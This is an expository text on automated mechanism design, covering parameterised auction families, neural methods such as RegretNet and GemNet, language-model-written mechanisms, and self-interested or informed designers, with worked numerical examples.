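The number of types can be just as big a problem. A sale of five items has 31 possible bundles. Even if each bundle can have only two values, a bidder has 2³¹ possible types, more than two billion. The count is smaller if a bundle is worth the sum of its items, but ten possible values for each of five items still make 100,000 types per bidder. Sandholm's overview describes a shorter way to write down problems like this, where preferences split into independent issues. Randomised design then takes polynomial time in the length of the shorter description, which can make it exponentially faster.

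Bidders' values usually lie in a continuous range. For example, a bidder may value a painting at any amount between 0 and 1. The program can only handle finitely many types, so the designer has to replace the range with a grid. Curry and colleagues report that grids fine enough to be accurate make the problem very hard to solve in practice, even with few items.

Another problem with a coarse grid is that the computed mechanism has no entry for values between grid points. Rounding each report to the nearest grid point fills the gaps but can destroy the incentive to be honest. Suppose a program working in steps of 0.25 sets a price of 0.5 for a single buyer. A buyer who values the item at 0.4 and says so is rounded up to 0.5 and pays more than the item is worth to them. They would do better to report 0.3, which rounds down to 0.25, and avoid the purchase. For Bayesian mechanisms, Curry and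 colleagues cite several methods that turn approximate incentive compatibility into exact incentive compatibility and limit the loss of revenue or total value.

None of these repairs makes the full table smaller, so *Computationally Feasible Automated Mechanism Design* proposes searching only within a family of mechanisms that has a few adjustable parameters. The designer picks the family, optimises within it, and then works out how much a mechanism outside it could improve on the result.

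## How are mechanisms designed when exact solution is too slow?

Searching within a family of rules with a few adjustable numbers avoids computing the full table. In a second-price auction with a minimum price, for example, that price is the only adjustable number, however many people bid.

A designer who searches only the chosen family may miss mechanisms that earn more. Suppose two bidders value an item at amounts spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and either may stay out. Rules that always sell the item earn the seller at most 1/3 on average, which the second-price auction achieves. If the seller may also keep the item and sets a minimum price of 0.5, average revenue rises to 5/12, which is 25% more.

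### Tuning the numbers in a fixed set of rules

Vorobeychik, Reeves and Wellman (2012), in *Constrained Automated Mechanism Design for Infinite Games of Incomplete Information*, searched families of this kind without requiring truthful reports, because the revelation principle can fail once the designer restricts the rules. In one example, two people disagree about which of two options to take. Each makes a bid, and the higher bidder gets their preferred option and pays the other *ha* + *kb*, where *a* is the higher bid, *b* is the lower, and the designer chooses *h* and *k* between 0 and 1.

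Suppose that getting their way is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, with all values equally likely, and that the designer wants the winner and loser to gain as equally as possible. The only truthful rule in the family has the winner pay the loser a third of the winner's own bid. The winner's value averages 2/3, so the winner keeps 4/9 on average and the loser receives 2/9, a gap of 2/9. If the winner instead pays the loser the amount the loser bid, someone with value *t* does best to bid t/3 + 1/6. The winner then keeps 7/18 on average and the loser receives 5/18, which halves the gap to 1/9.

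The fairer rule has a truthful version, in which a broker collects the true values and charges the winner a third of the loser's value plus 1/6. But no choice of *h* and *k* produces the constant 1/6, so a search limited to truthful members of the family would miss the better outcome.

The program of Vorobeychik and colleagues chooses values for the parameters and computes how self-interested players would bid. It starts from some bidding strategy, computes the best reply to it, then the best reply to that, and continues until the strategies stop changing. It then estimates the objective from sampled types and tries nearby parameter values. The search method, simulated annealing, usually moves to better candidates but sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck too early. In the fairness problem, it found the best rule from every random starting point.

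The program also samples types to check that people would want to take part. If none of *N* sampled types would lose by joining, the designer can be confident to degree 1 − α that at most a share *p* of all types would, provided that *N* is at least log α / log(1 − *p*) − 1. The program used 50 samples, which is enough to be 95% confident that at least 94% of types would not lose by joining. Raising that share to 99.9% would take about 3,000 samples.

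These searches can miss good mechanisms without any sign of it. In one auction problem where each bidder disliked the other's gains, a search for the highest revenue found a mechanism that earned about 0.44. A search for the best equal mix of revenue and total value then found one that earned 0.52 after it was adjusted so that everybody was willing to join.

Other researchers have used similar methods on double auctions, in which many buyers and sellers submit offers, as on a stock exchange. These auctions are often too complex to analyse by hand. Dave Cliff and Steve Phelps used evolutionary algorithms, which keep the best candidates and vary them, to tune parts of the rules. Niu, Cai and Parsons, in *A Grey-Box Approach to Automated Mechanism Design*, assembled whole markets from building blocks that each set one rule, such as which offers the market accepts, when it matches them or how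 it sets prices. Even with the fee fixed at 10% of traders' profits, the blocks can form more than 1,200,000 different markets.

At each step, their program builds two new markets from blocks and picks two more from a list of the ten best so far. These four compete against four standard markets in a simulation, in which 120 trading programs choose where to trade on each of 500 days. A market scores for attracting traders, making profits and turning offers into trades. Each block's score is the average score of the markets that used it, and the program picks high-scoring blocks more often. A run has 200 steps, so it builds at most 400 new markets. The search can succeed only if blocks that do well in one combination tend to do well in others.

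The best markets that Niu and colleagues found beat strong known opponents, but the method does not ensure that these markets are truthful. The traders all followed one of four standard strategies, so the scores do not measure how the markets would perform with traders who look for ways to exploit them.

### Affine maximisers

A designer can avoid this problem by choosing a family in which every mechanism is strategyproof. The most widely used one generalises the VCG mechanism. An affine maximiser gives each participant a positive weight wᵢ and each outcome a bonus λ(o), both fixed before anybody reports. It picks the outcome o* that maximises

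Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ(o, θᵢ) + λ(o),

and participant *i* pays

pᵢ = (1/wᵢ) { maxₒ [Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ vⱼ(o, θⱼ) + λ(o)] − [Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ vⱼ(o*, θⱼ) + λ(o*)] }.

With equal weights and no bonuses, this is the VCG mechanism. The general form is strategyproof for the same reason as VCG, because *i*'s payoff multiplied by wᵢ equals the total that the mechanism maximises, minus a term that *i* cannot influence.

In the sale of the painting, Ana values it at 10 and pays Ben's bid of 7 under VCG. If the seller gives a bonus of 8 to the outcome "keep the painting", Ana still wins but pays 8, so the bonus works as a minimum price. If the seller instead gives Ben a weight of 1.3, his bid counts as 9.1 and Ana pays 9.1. A weight of 1.5 would be too high, because Ben's bid would count as 10.5 and he would win, paying 10/1.5, or about 6.67. A program can adjust the weights and bonuses to raise average revenue without giving bidders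 a reason to lie.

Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that every strategyproof mechanism is an affine maximiser if participants may attach any value to each outcome and at least three outcomes are possible. Curry and colleagues point out in the survey *Automated Mechanism Design* that the assumption about values is strange for an auction, because it would mean that a bidder might care to any degree, positively or negatively, about what the other bidders win.

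When bidders care only about what they win themselves, some strategyproof rules are not affine maximisers. Suppose Ana and Ben each value an item at between 0 and 1, and Ana wins whenever her bid exceeds the square of Ben's. If she wins, she pays his bid squared, and if he wins, he pays the square root of hers. Neither can change the price they face, so both do best by bidding truthfully. On a plot of Ana's bid against Ben's, a curve separates the bids where she wins from those where he wins. An affine maximiser's weights and bonuses can produce only straight boundaries, so none matches this rule. For the same reason, the most profitable auction may not be an affine maximiser.

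### Learning from samples

Many designers have records of past participants rather than a prior. They can choose the mechanism in a family that would have done best on those records, but it may have done well only by luck. A sample-complexity bound gives a number of records that is enough to make this unlikely. With that many records, the average performance of every mechanism in the family on the records is within ε of its expected performance, with probability at least 1 − δ.

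For a family of *M* mechanisms whose revenue always lies between 0 and 1, a standard bound is

N ≥ ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²).

If a seller is choosing among 100 prices, and ε and δ are both 0.05, about 1,660 samples are enough. The price that did best on the sample may look up to 0.05 better than it is, and the truly best price may look up to 0.05 worse, so the seller loses at most 0.1 by trusting the sample.

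Affine maximisers have continuously adjustable weights, so *M* is infinite. The bounds then use a measure of how flexible the family is, such as its pseudodimension. This is the largest number of samples to which we can assign one revenue target each so that, for every subset of the samples, some mechanism in the family beats the targets on exactly that subset. A more flexible family can fit accidents of the data more closely, so it needs more samples. Curry and colleagues report that the revenue of affine maximisers varies with the weights regularly enough for researchers to prove such bounds.

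The guarantee covers only mechanisms in the family and participants from the same population as the sample. For a single interaction between unfamiliar parties, there may be no such sample. A designer who has a prior can draw as many samples from it as the bound requires, but this removes only sampling error, and the samples will still reflect any error in the prior.

### Finding a profitable lie and repairing the rules

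*Incremental Mechanism Design* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2007) proposes starting with a mechanism that people can manipulate and repairing it. A program finds cases where someone gains by lying and changes the mechanism so that telling the truth gives that person an outcome at least as good. It then searches for such cases again, since one repair can create another problem.

Suppose a seller charges a buyer whatever value they report, which may be 1, 2 or 3. A buyer with value 3 would rather claim 2, and a buyer with value 2 would rather claim 1. The program can remove both incentives to lie by charging 2 to a buyer who reports 3 and 1 to a buyer who reports 2. But a buyer with value 3 can now pay 1 by claiming 2, so the program lowers the price for reporting 3 to 1 as well. Everybody then pays 1 and nobody has a reason to lie. If the three values are equally likely, however, a fixed price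 of 2 would earn 4/3 on average, so the repairs have not produced the most profitable mechanism.

The method can still produce well-known rules. If it starts from an auction in which bidders pay what they bid, one round of repairs gives the VCG mechanism. Ana's best lie is to bid just enough to beat Ben's 7, so the program charges her 7 when she truthfully reports 10. In voting, where no acceptable rule is strategyproof in general, the method starts with the rule that the candidate with the most first choices wins and adds a runoff between the two leading candidates.

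For public projects, one variant ends with the rule that everyone pays an equal share and anyone can refuse. For the bridge that costs 6, West and East would each pay 3, so it would be built only if both valued it highly. The expected gain would be 0.24 × 15 = 3.6, compared with 5.76 for the best lottery-free strategyproof mechanism the solver found for that setting.

Repairs save computation because the designer does not need the whole table. To work out the repaired outcome for one set of reports, a program only has to look at the sets that differ from it in one person's report. With ten participants and four types each, there are 30 such sets, while the table has 1,048,576 rows. Each further round of repairs extends the search to sets that differ in one more report, so the saving disappears after several rounds.

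If the program stops early, some profitable lies may remain. Conitzer and Sandholm argue that these will be hard for participants to discover, because the designer's own program did not find them. This argument fails if a participant has more computing power or a better algorithm than the designer.

A designer can rarely count on benefiting from participants' failure to find their best lie, because few mechanisms guarantee that benefit. Othman and Sandholm proved in *The Cost and Windfall of Manipulability* that if a mechanism does strictly better than the best truthful one whenever any participant fails to play its best lie, then each participant can have at most one type that gains by lying.

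### RegretNet: training a network to make lies unprofitable

A neural network can represent far more mechanisms than a family with a few parameters. It is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them in small steps to reduce a quantity called the loss. Paul Dütting and colleagues used neural networks to design auctions and called the approach differentiable economics. Their RegretNet handles any number of bidders and items.

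RegretNet consists of two networks, and both take all the bids as input. The allocation network gives zᵢⱼ, the probability that bidder *i* gets item *j*. Its last layer makes the probabilities for each item add up to at most 1, so the auction never sells an item twice. The payment network gives a fraction p̃ᵢ between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who then pays

pᵢ = p̃ᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ bᵢⱼ,

where bᵢⱼ is the bidder's reported value for item *j*. A truthful bidder therefore never pays more than the expected value of what they receive.

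Nothing in this structure makes the auction strategyproof. The designer instead measures how much bidders could gain by lying and adds a penalty for it. Bidder *i*'s expected regret is

regretᵢ = E[ maxᵣ Uᵢ(r, θ₋ᵢ; θᵢ) − Uᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ; θᵢ) ],

and in its simplest form the loss is

Loss = −E[Σᵢ pᵢ(θ)] + α Σᵢ regretᵢ.

We can see the effect of α in the sale of one item to two bidders with values between 0 and 1. If both bid truthfully in a first-price auction, the seller earns 2/3 on average. But the winner could have gained the difference between the two values by bidding just above the other bid. Each bidder's expected regret is therefore 1/6, and the loss is −2/3 + α/3. The second-price auction with a minimum price of 0.5 has no regret and a loss of −5/12, which is lower once α exceeds 3/4. With a smaller α, training would favour the first-price auction, even though it gives bidders a reason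 to lie.

The computer cannot try every possible lie, so it searches for good ones as it trains:

1. It draws a batch of type profiles from the prior or from data.
2. For each bidder and profile, it starts with a false report *r* and keeps the weights fixed. It then moves *r* repeatedly in the direction that most increases the bidder's payoff, r ← r + η ∂Uᵢ/∂r, where η is the size of the step.
3. It uses the bidder's gain from the resulting lie to estimate regret, and computes the loss.
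4. It keeps the lies fixed and changes the weights to reduce the loss, then begins again with a new batch.

Curry and colleagues report that this drives measured regret close to zero and the resulting auctions often seem close to the best possible. However, the search for lies can stop at one that is better than all similar lies but not the best overall, so the true regret may be higher. A low average can also hide large gains for rare types. If one bidder type in 100,000 could gain 0.5 by lying, that adds only 0.000005 to average regret. Even a small gain may lead bidders to change their bids a lot. Establishing a firm limit on a trained network's regret requires separate certification methods.

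### RochetNet: learning a menu for one bidder

If there is only one bidder, a different network from Dütting and colleagues removes regret completely. RochetNet's weights are themselves a menu. Each entry *k* has a list αₖ of the probabilities of receiving each item, and a price βₖ. One further entry gives nothing and costs nothing. A bidder whose values for the items are *v* receives the entry that is best for them, with a payoff of

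u(v) = maxₖ (v · αₖ − βₖ),

where v · αₖ is the expected value of the items in that entry.

The menu does not depend on what the bidder reports, and the network picks the bidder's best entry, so the mechanism is exactly strategyproof at every stage of training. Poor training may reduce revenue, but it never gives the bidder a reason to lie. RochetNet can learn menus like the earlier one for a single buyer, which offered each of two items for 1 and a lottery ticket for 0.75.

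Training has to approximate the choice of the best menu entry. A tiny change in a price usually doesn't change which entry is best, so an exact choice would give the computer no direction in which to improve the menu. During training, the computer therefore spreads the choice over all the entries, with most of the weight on the best ones. The finished mechanism uses the exact maximum. Training works better with many more entries than the final menu needs, and most of them end up unused. Researchers have proved some of the learned menus optimal by solving the dual problem by hand.

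### GemNet: one menu for each bidder

*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) extended this idea to several bidders. It has a separate pair of networks for each bidder, one for the bundles on that bidder's menu and one for their prices. Both take only the other bidders' bids as input. Any strategyproof mechanism takes the form of such menus, so a large enough network can in principle learn the best auction. The method covers bidders who value a bundle at the sum of its items' values and bidders who want only one item.

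The difficulty is that two bidders may choose the same item. In an example from the paper, Squirrel's best choice is the acorn and Panda's is the acorn together with another item. Reducing both bidders' chances of getting the acorn until they add up to 1 would make Panda's chance depend on what Squirrel chose. Squirrel chooses from a menu that depends on Panda's bid, so Panda could gain by changing its bid to make Squirrel's price less attractive, leading Squirrel to give up the acorn.

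GemNet therefore has to find menus from which bidders can choose freely without together taking more of an item than is available. During training, it adds a penalty to the loss whenever their choices exceed the supply. This makes over-allocation rare but does not rule it out, so a second stage adjusts the prices.

For two bidders, it is enough to adjust one bidder's menus. The program lays a grid over the possible values and goes through these steps for each of Squirrel's grid values:

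1. It works out Panda's menu, which depends only on Squirrel's bid.
2. It goes through Panda's possible values on the grid. For each one, it finds what Squirrel would choose and marks the entries on Panda's menu that would clash with that choice.
3. It looks for the smallest total change in Panda's prices that makes Panda prefer some compatible entry to every clashing one, for all of Panda's grid values at once.

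Suppose Panda values the acorn at 2 and the other item at 6, and its menu offers both for 5 or the other item alone for 4. Panda gains 3 from the pair and 2 from the single item, so it chooses the pair and clashes with Squirrel over the acorn. If the price of the pair rises to 6.1, Panda gains only 1.9 from it and takes the single item instead. The same price change can also change Panda's choice at its other possible values, so all of these values have to be considered together. A mixed integer program does this, using variables that must be 0 or 1 to record which compatible entry is best for Panda. A solution always exists, because prices can be set so high that Panda prefers to buy nothing.

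This rules out clashes only at grid points. To cover the values in between, Wang and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant L of the bundle networks, which limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. Let ε be the distance between neighbouring grid points. No bid is further than ε/2 from the nearest grid point, so each bidder's probability of receiving an item differs by at most Lε/2 from its value at that point. With *n* bidders, the total differs by at most nLε/2. If the bundles chosen at the grid points allocate no more than 1 − nLε/2 of each item, the same choices allocate at most 1 of it between grid points.

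Bidders might also choose a different entry between grid points. The program therefore requires Panda's best compatible entry to beat every other entry by a margin larger than any change that moving away from the grid point could cause through Panda's values, the bundles or the prices. That entry then stays ahead of the others. When the auction runs, each bidder's menu uses the price changes from the grid point closest to the others' bids. The bidder's own bid still does not affect the menu, so the auction is exactly strategyproof.

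Large margins would mean large price changes and lower revenue, so training also keeps the Lipschitz constant small, often between 0.00001 and 0.0001. With two bidders and a grid spacing of 0.01, the margin on the allocation is then at most 0.000001. With such a small constant, the bundles on a menu hardly change with the other bidders' bids, so the menus must adapt mainly through their prices.

The adjustment would be far too slow without shortcuts. For two bidders, two items and 100 × 100 grid points per bidder, the basic method requires 10,000 integer programs that take 9,771 seconds each on average, or about three years if run one after another. The trained menus rarely clash, so the method can skip grid points where they don't and keep most of the bidders' original choices. With these and other shortcuts, 3,527 programs remain and take about a second each, or roughly an hour in total.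 The number of programs still grows exponentially with the number of bidders and items.

Wang and colleagues compared the neural methods on auctions from earlier research, with up to 8 bidders and 10 items. In every setting, GemNet earned more than networks that learn affine maximisers and slightly less than RegretNet. This gap is hard to interpret because RegretNet's revenue figures assume truthful bids in an auction that does not fully reward them. GemNet was also the only neural method to reproduce the one known exact solution for a strategyproof auction with several bidders and items. In March 2025, Curry and colleagues described it as the state of the art.

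They also note that most research on neural methods assumes at least hundreds of thousands of samples. A designer who can draw samples from a prior can easily generate that many, but one who has only records of real participants will struggle to get enough.

### Rules written as short programs

The menus of RochetNet and GemNet are easier to interpret than RegretNet's output, but a neural network still produces them. Another approach is to search directly for mechanisms written as short programs. Narayanaswami, Chaudhuri and colleagues did this in *Automating Mechanism Design with Program Synthesis* (2022), using a small programming language for each problem. Each language contained only the operations that a sensible rule might need.

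The search starts with a random program and changes a small part of it, such as a condition or an operator. It then tunes the numbers in the new program, simulates how agents behave under it, and computes a score. If the new score J′ is at least as high as the old score J, the search keeps the change. Otherwise it keeps the change with probability e^{β(J′ − J)}, where β controls how readily it accepts worse programs.

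In one test, two simulated drivers had to cross an intersection. The search covered 1,411,344 combinations of how two traffic lights would change and when to penalise each driver. The drivers learned by trial and error to maximise their own rewards. A set of rules scored 0 if the drivers met at the intersection, incurred a penalty or failed to arrive, and otherwise e^{−Δt}, where Δt was the difference between their travel times. In one of the best results, each light alternated between green and red, and drivers were penalised for crossing on red. One driver had to wait a step longer than the other, so the score was e⁻¹, or 0.368.

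The other test was a small economy in which two agents gathered wood and stone and a third bought these materials to build houses. The search produced programs that set taxes and prices according to how plentiful the materials were. The goal was to make the agents' payoffs as equal as possible, and the best programs scored 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect equality. One of them set a high price for stone when its abundance, on a scale up to 1, was below 0.525, and a high price for wood when its abundance was below 0.778.

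These programs are easy to read, but the method guarantees nothing about incentives. The traffic rules work for drivers who learn as the simulation assumed. In the economy, the agents followed fixed routines whatever the taxes and prices were, so the score of 0.88 does not show how self-interested agents would respond. Narayanaswami and colleagues call this a major limitation. Letting the agents relearn under every candidate program would make the search much slower.

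### Mechanisms written by language models

According to Novikov, since 2023 learning AI systems have designed mechanisms as well as participated in them. A clear example is *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2025). People still choose the objective there, unlike in cases where agents adopt rules for themselves.

The language model writes only one function, such as the rule for who wins an item. Hand-written code then corrects the function so that the mechanism is strategyproof, and scores the mechanism's performance on thousands of sampled bids. The program stores the function with its score. In the next round, it shows the model some earlier functions and asks for a new one, sometimes with an instruction to combine or modify them. Because the code scores each function after correcting it, the search favours functions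 that need little correction.

For a single item, the correction ensures that a winner who raises their bid still wins. Suppose the model writes a rule under which Ana wins if she bids between 3 and 5 or above 8. The correction finds the lowest price above which she always wins, which is 8, and offers her the item at that price. If she bids 4, the seller keeps the item. The price depends only on the other bids, so Ana has no reason to lie, whatever the original rule was. The published code looks for this price in steps of 0.00001, so it could miss a narrower range of losing bids.

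The method's first test was to rediscover Myerson's formula for the most profitable single-item auction. Each bid *v* receives a score, called the virtual valuation,

v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v),

where f is the probability density of the bidder's value and F(v) is the probability that the value is at most *v*. The seller gives the item to the bidder with the highest score, unless all the scores are negative. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached the formula after about 200 rounds of trial and error. More capable models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, produced it within one or two rounds, apparently because they already knew it. When the researchers removed the sentence "You are a mechanism design expert" from the instructions, GPT-4o no longer made the connection at once and had to search as well. Only the slower searches are evidence that the method can find a formula the model does not recall.

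A harder problem was returning the money the VCG mechanism collects when there is no seller to keep it. Four bidders compete for two identical items, and each wants one. Both winners pay the third-highest bid, so if values are uniform between 0 and 1, the total payment averages 0.8. Each bidder's refund may depend only on the others' bids, and the mechanism must never return more than it collected.

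If the model's function would return too much money, the correction has to reduce the amounts. Deducting a share of the excess from each bidder's amount would create the same problem as reducing the chances of Squirrel and Panda, because a bidder's own bid could affect the reduction. The correction therefore gives each bidder the largest reduction that any bid from that bidder could have caused, given the others' bids. This may reduce the amounts more than necessary, but it keeps the mechanism strategyproof.

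The last problem was to maximise revenue from one item when two bidders' values are correlated. The table gives the average results for both problems. One version of the method used the language model to imitate a trained RegretNet rather than to maximise the objective directly.

| Method | Money returned, of 0.8 collected | Revenue, correlated bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rule derived by hand | 0.4935 | 0.3857 |
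| Language model | 0.5838 | 0.3857 |
| Language model imitating RegretNet | 0.5917 | 0.3857 |
| RegretNet | 0.6254 | 0.3878 |

In the redistribution problem, the language model returned about 73% of the money, compared with 62% for the hand-derived rule and 78% for RegretNet. RegretNet's input in this problem was only the other bidders' bids, so its advantage did not come from incentives to lie. In the revenue problem, RegretNet's lead was only about 0.5%, and some of it may come from incentives to lie that training had not removed. Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 for both problems and expected better models to improve the results. Much stronger models have since appeared, so these early scores don't show what the method can do now.

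The functions are a few lines long, and a person can often see what they do. One function from the revenue problem in effect gives the item to the higher bidder if that bid is above 0.5. To know that truthful bidding is safe, however, a bidder also has to understand the correction, because it determines the price. If the language model writes a poor function, revenue may be low or the item may go unsold, but the correction ensures that bidders have no reason to lie. People still have to devise a suitable correction for each new kind of problem.

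## What changes when the designer has a stake?

A designer can use the same solver to find the most profitable rules instead of the most efficient ones by changing only the objective. A party that proposes rules during a negotiation usually has a reason to make that change. *Automated Mechanism Design* shows the effect on the divorcing couple and their painting by replacing the benevolent arbitrator with a for-profit one who wants to collect as much in fees as possible.

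### An arbitrator who maximises fees

The couple's values are the same as before, and each spouse again has a low attachment with probability 0.8. The solver had to find deterministic rules that were strategyproof and individually rational ex post, with staying out worth 0. In its solution, the arbitrator takes each spouse's entire gain:

| | Husband reports low | Husband reports high |
|---|---|---|
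| Wife reports low | painting burns, each spouse receives 10 | husband gets it for 100 |
| Wife reports high | wife gets it for 100 | wife gets it for 100 |

The wife buys the painting with probability 0.2, and the husband buys it with probability 0.16. With probability 0.64 both report low, and the arbitrator burns the painting and pays 20 in compensation. The expected income is

0.20 × 100 + 0.16 × 100 − 0.64 × 20 = 23.2.

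Burning the painting when both spouses report low raises the arbitrator's income. Suppose the arbitrator instead sold it to the husband for 2 in that case. A husband who values it at 100 would then report low, so the arbitrator could never charge him more than 2 when the wife reports low. Income would fall to 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 2 = 21.6. Joint ownership for a fee of 1 each also brings in 21.6, because a highly attached spouse could claim to be low and keep a gain of 49, which limits what the arbitrator can charge.

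Burning is the only outcome that neither spouse would value more if their attachment were high, so it gives neither a reason to hide a high attachment. Compared with selling to the husband for 2, it costs the arbitrator 22 in 64% of cases and brings in an extra 98 in 16%, for a net gain of 1.6 on average. The couple loses much more than this. They kept 36.88 on average under the benevolent arbitrator's best deterministic rules with payments, and now they keep nothing.

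### What participation constraints protect

Conitzer and Sandholm studied self-interested designers in general in *Self-interested Automated Mechanism Design and Implications for Optimal Combinatorial Auctions*. Such a designer keeps the payments and may have its own preferences over outcomes. It cares about the participants' preferences only because they can refuse to take part. If they couldn't refuse, it could charge them any amount.

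Conitzer and Sandholm conclude that even a self-interested designer will choose an outcome that makes participants reasonably well off. In the divorce example, this means only that each spouse does as well as they would by staying out, because the participation constraint guarantees them that much and the arbitrator gives them no more.

Individual rationality therefore guarantees the couple only what they would get by refusing. Suppose that a couple who refuse arbitration remain joint owners, which is worth 1 to a spouse with a low attachment and 50 to one with a high attachment. The arbitrator's best rules then leave the painting in joint ownership if both spouses make the same report. If only one reports high, that spouse buys the painting for 50, of which the other receives 1 and the arbitrator keeps 49. The painting never burns, the couple keeps 21.6 on average, and the arbitrator earns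 an average of 0.32 × 49 = 15.68. The arbitrator earned 23.2 when refusing left the couple with nothing. A proposer can therefore gain by making refusal worse, and individual rationality does not prevent this.

The timing of the constraint also matters. The bets in the Crémer-McLean sale are individually rational ex interim, but an ex post constraint would exclude them because a buyer can lose money.

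Conitzer and Sandholm proved that lotteries make the computation easier for self-interested designers too, including in auctions where a bidder values a bundle only as much as the best item in it. Lotteries can also let the designer take more from participants. In the earlier sale of items A and B to one buyer, the lottery ticket raised revenue only by removing the gain of a buyer who wanted A.

### When the proposal itself is informative

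The arbitrator had no private information, but a party that proposes rules during a negotiation usually has some. Economists call this party the principal. *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal* (Myerson, 1983) describes the dilemma it faces. To keep its information hidden, the principal must propose the same rules whatever that information is, but the rules it prefers may depend on the information.

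*Neo-Optimum* (Mylovanov and Tröger, 2025) illustrates this with a worker who proposes terms to an employer. In our numerical version, the worker's productivity is 1 or 2, and only the worker knows which. The terms specify a wage *w* and a task level *e*. The employer receives the worker's productivity minus *w*, and so gains nothing from the task. The worker's payoff is *w* − *e*/productivity, so the task burdens a more productive worker less.

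A productive worker would like a wage of 2 and no task. But an unproductive worker would propose the same terms, so the employer would expect a loss and refuse. The productive worker can instead propose a wage of 2 with a task level of 1. An unproductive worker would get 2 − 1 = 1 from these terms, no more than from a wage of 1 without a task, and so has no reason to propose them. The employer can therefore infer that the worker is productive, and the worker gets 2 − ½ = 1.5.

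Alternatively, both types can propose no task and a wage equal to average productivity, and the employer learns nothing. Which is better for a productive worker depends on how common such workers are:

| Probability that the worker is productive | Terms | Unproductive worker gets | Productive worker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | separate terms | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | same wage, 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
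| 0.75 | separate terms | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | same wage, 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

Mylovanov and Tröger's proposed solution selects whichever terms the productive worker prefers. With these numbers, those are separate terms if the probability is below ½ and a common wage if it is above ½.

A seller of goods can face the same problem. *Myerson Mechanism Design* (Rasmusen, 2005) gives an example in which a seller has 100 units, each worth $40 to the seller and $50 to the buyer if quality is high, or $20 and $30 if it is low. Only the seller can see the quality. Suppose a seller of low-quality goods can sell everything at $30, for a gain of $10 a unit. If high-quality goods sell at $50, a seller who passes off low-quality goods as high-quality gains $30 on each unit sold. To make this unprofitable, the high-quality seller can offer no more than a third of the stock. The rest stays unsold, although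 the buyer values it more than the seller does.

### The inscrutability principle

In the worker's case, both types could make the same proposal, combining their separate terms. After the employer accepts, the worker chooses between a wage of 1 without a task and a wage of 2 with task level 1. The outcomes are the same as before, but the employer learns nothing from the proposal. By Myerson's inscrutability principle, this holds generally. A single informed principal can propose the same mechanism for all its types and still achieve whatever it could by proposing different mechanisms for different types.

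Galperti (2012) sets out the argument in *Common Agency with Informed Principals*. If each type of principal would propose a different mechanism, a combined mechanism can ask the principal to report its type in confidence and then apply the mechanism that this type would have proposed. If the participants would take part and report truthfully after learning the principal's type, they will also do so without knowing it, because a choice that is best in every case is best on average. The principal has no reason to misreport either, since each type could already have proposed another type's mechanism and chose not to.

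The principle simplifies the search for the best rules, but it does not make every uninformative proposal acceptable. Each option in the worker's menu pays what the worker it is meant for produces, so the employer can accept the menu whatever it believes about the worker. Under the common wage of 1.75, the employer gains 0.25 from a productive worker and loses 0.75 from an unproductive one. It expects to break even only if it still believes, after seeing the proposal, that the worker is productive with probability 0.75. Myerson calls a mechanism safe if its guarantees would still hold if the participants learned the principal's type, which is true of the menu but not of the common wage.

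The employer's suspicion alone can sustain a worse outcome. Suppose the probability of a productive worker is 0.75, but the employer takes any proposal other than the menu as a sign of low productivity. It will then refuse the common wage, so both types will propose the menu, although both would prefer the common wage. This outcome meets the usual definition of equilibrium. Mylovanov and Tröger designed their solution to exclude such cases and proved that it includes every solution of the kind Myerson had proposed.

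None of this matters much if the principal's secret concerns only its own preferences. For example, a seller who values a painting at *c* and faces bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1 earns the most by setting a minimum price of (1 + *c*)/2, so a minimum of 0.7 reveals that the seller values the painting at 0.4. The bidders' values do not depend on this, so their best bids stay the same. Mylovanov and Tröger (2008), in *Optimal Auction Design and Irrelevance of Privacy of Information*, proved that in classical auctions of this kind the seller offers the same mechanism whether or not its costs are secret. If the seller instead knew that the painting might be a forgery, the bidders would have good reason to study its proposal. The seller may also dislike disclosing its costs because they can be trade secrets, as *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) points out.

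The inscrutability principle has limits that matter for rules proposed during an interaction. It requires that the principal can send its own report to the mechanism after the others have accepted it. It can also fail when the parties would play a game if the mechanism were refused, because what they learn from the proposal can change how they would play. *Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment* (2022) shows that a proposer may then strictly prefer to reveal something through its choice of mechanism. The principle holds again if the parties can threaten to release information if anyone refuses.

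### Will the designer follow its own rules?

So far, the designer could choose the rules but had to follow them. In the second-price auction for the painting, Ana bids 10, Ben bids 7 and Ana should pay 7. If the bids are private, the auctioneer can claim that somebody bid 9.90 and charge Ana that amount. Ana cannot detect the lie, because a real bid of 9.90 would have looked the same to her.

*Credible Mechanisms* (Akbarpour and Li, 2018) gives several cases of such behaviour. An auctioneer in Connecticut admitted to charging a trusting customer his full mailed bids even when the next-highest bids were much lower. A trade newsletter reported that some online advertising auctions raised their minimum prices after the bids came in. Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out invented bids, known as chandelier bids.

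Their model treats the auctioneer as another player, who speaks to each participant privately, as if by telephone. Three definitions capture what it can get away with:

- A participant's observation has an innocent explanation if it could have arisen, for some types of the other participants, with the auctioneer following the rules.
- A deviation from the rules is safe if every participant's observation always has an innocent explanation.
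- A mechanism is credible if the auctioneer expects to gain nothing from any safe deviation when the participants play as intended.

The fee-maximising arbitrator's rules are not credible if each spouse learns only whether they get the painting and what they owe. When both report low, the arbitrator can tell each that the other has bought the painting, keep it and save the 20 in compensation. This raises expected fees from 23.2 to 36. The couple would discover the deception only by talking to each other.

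Akbarpour and Li began with auctions of one item in which each bidder submits one sealed bid and only the winner pays. They proved that such an auction is credible only if it is a first-price auction, apart from a variant in which one bidder may have the right to buy at a posted price. If the same winning bid could lead to two different prices, the auctioneer would always charge the higher one. The winner's price must therefore depend only on the winner's own bid, and the auctioneer then has an incentive to sell to the highest bidder.

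In a strategyproof auction, by contrast, the winner's price cannot depend on the winner's own bid. Only a fixed price meets both requirements.

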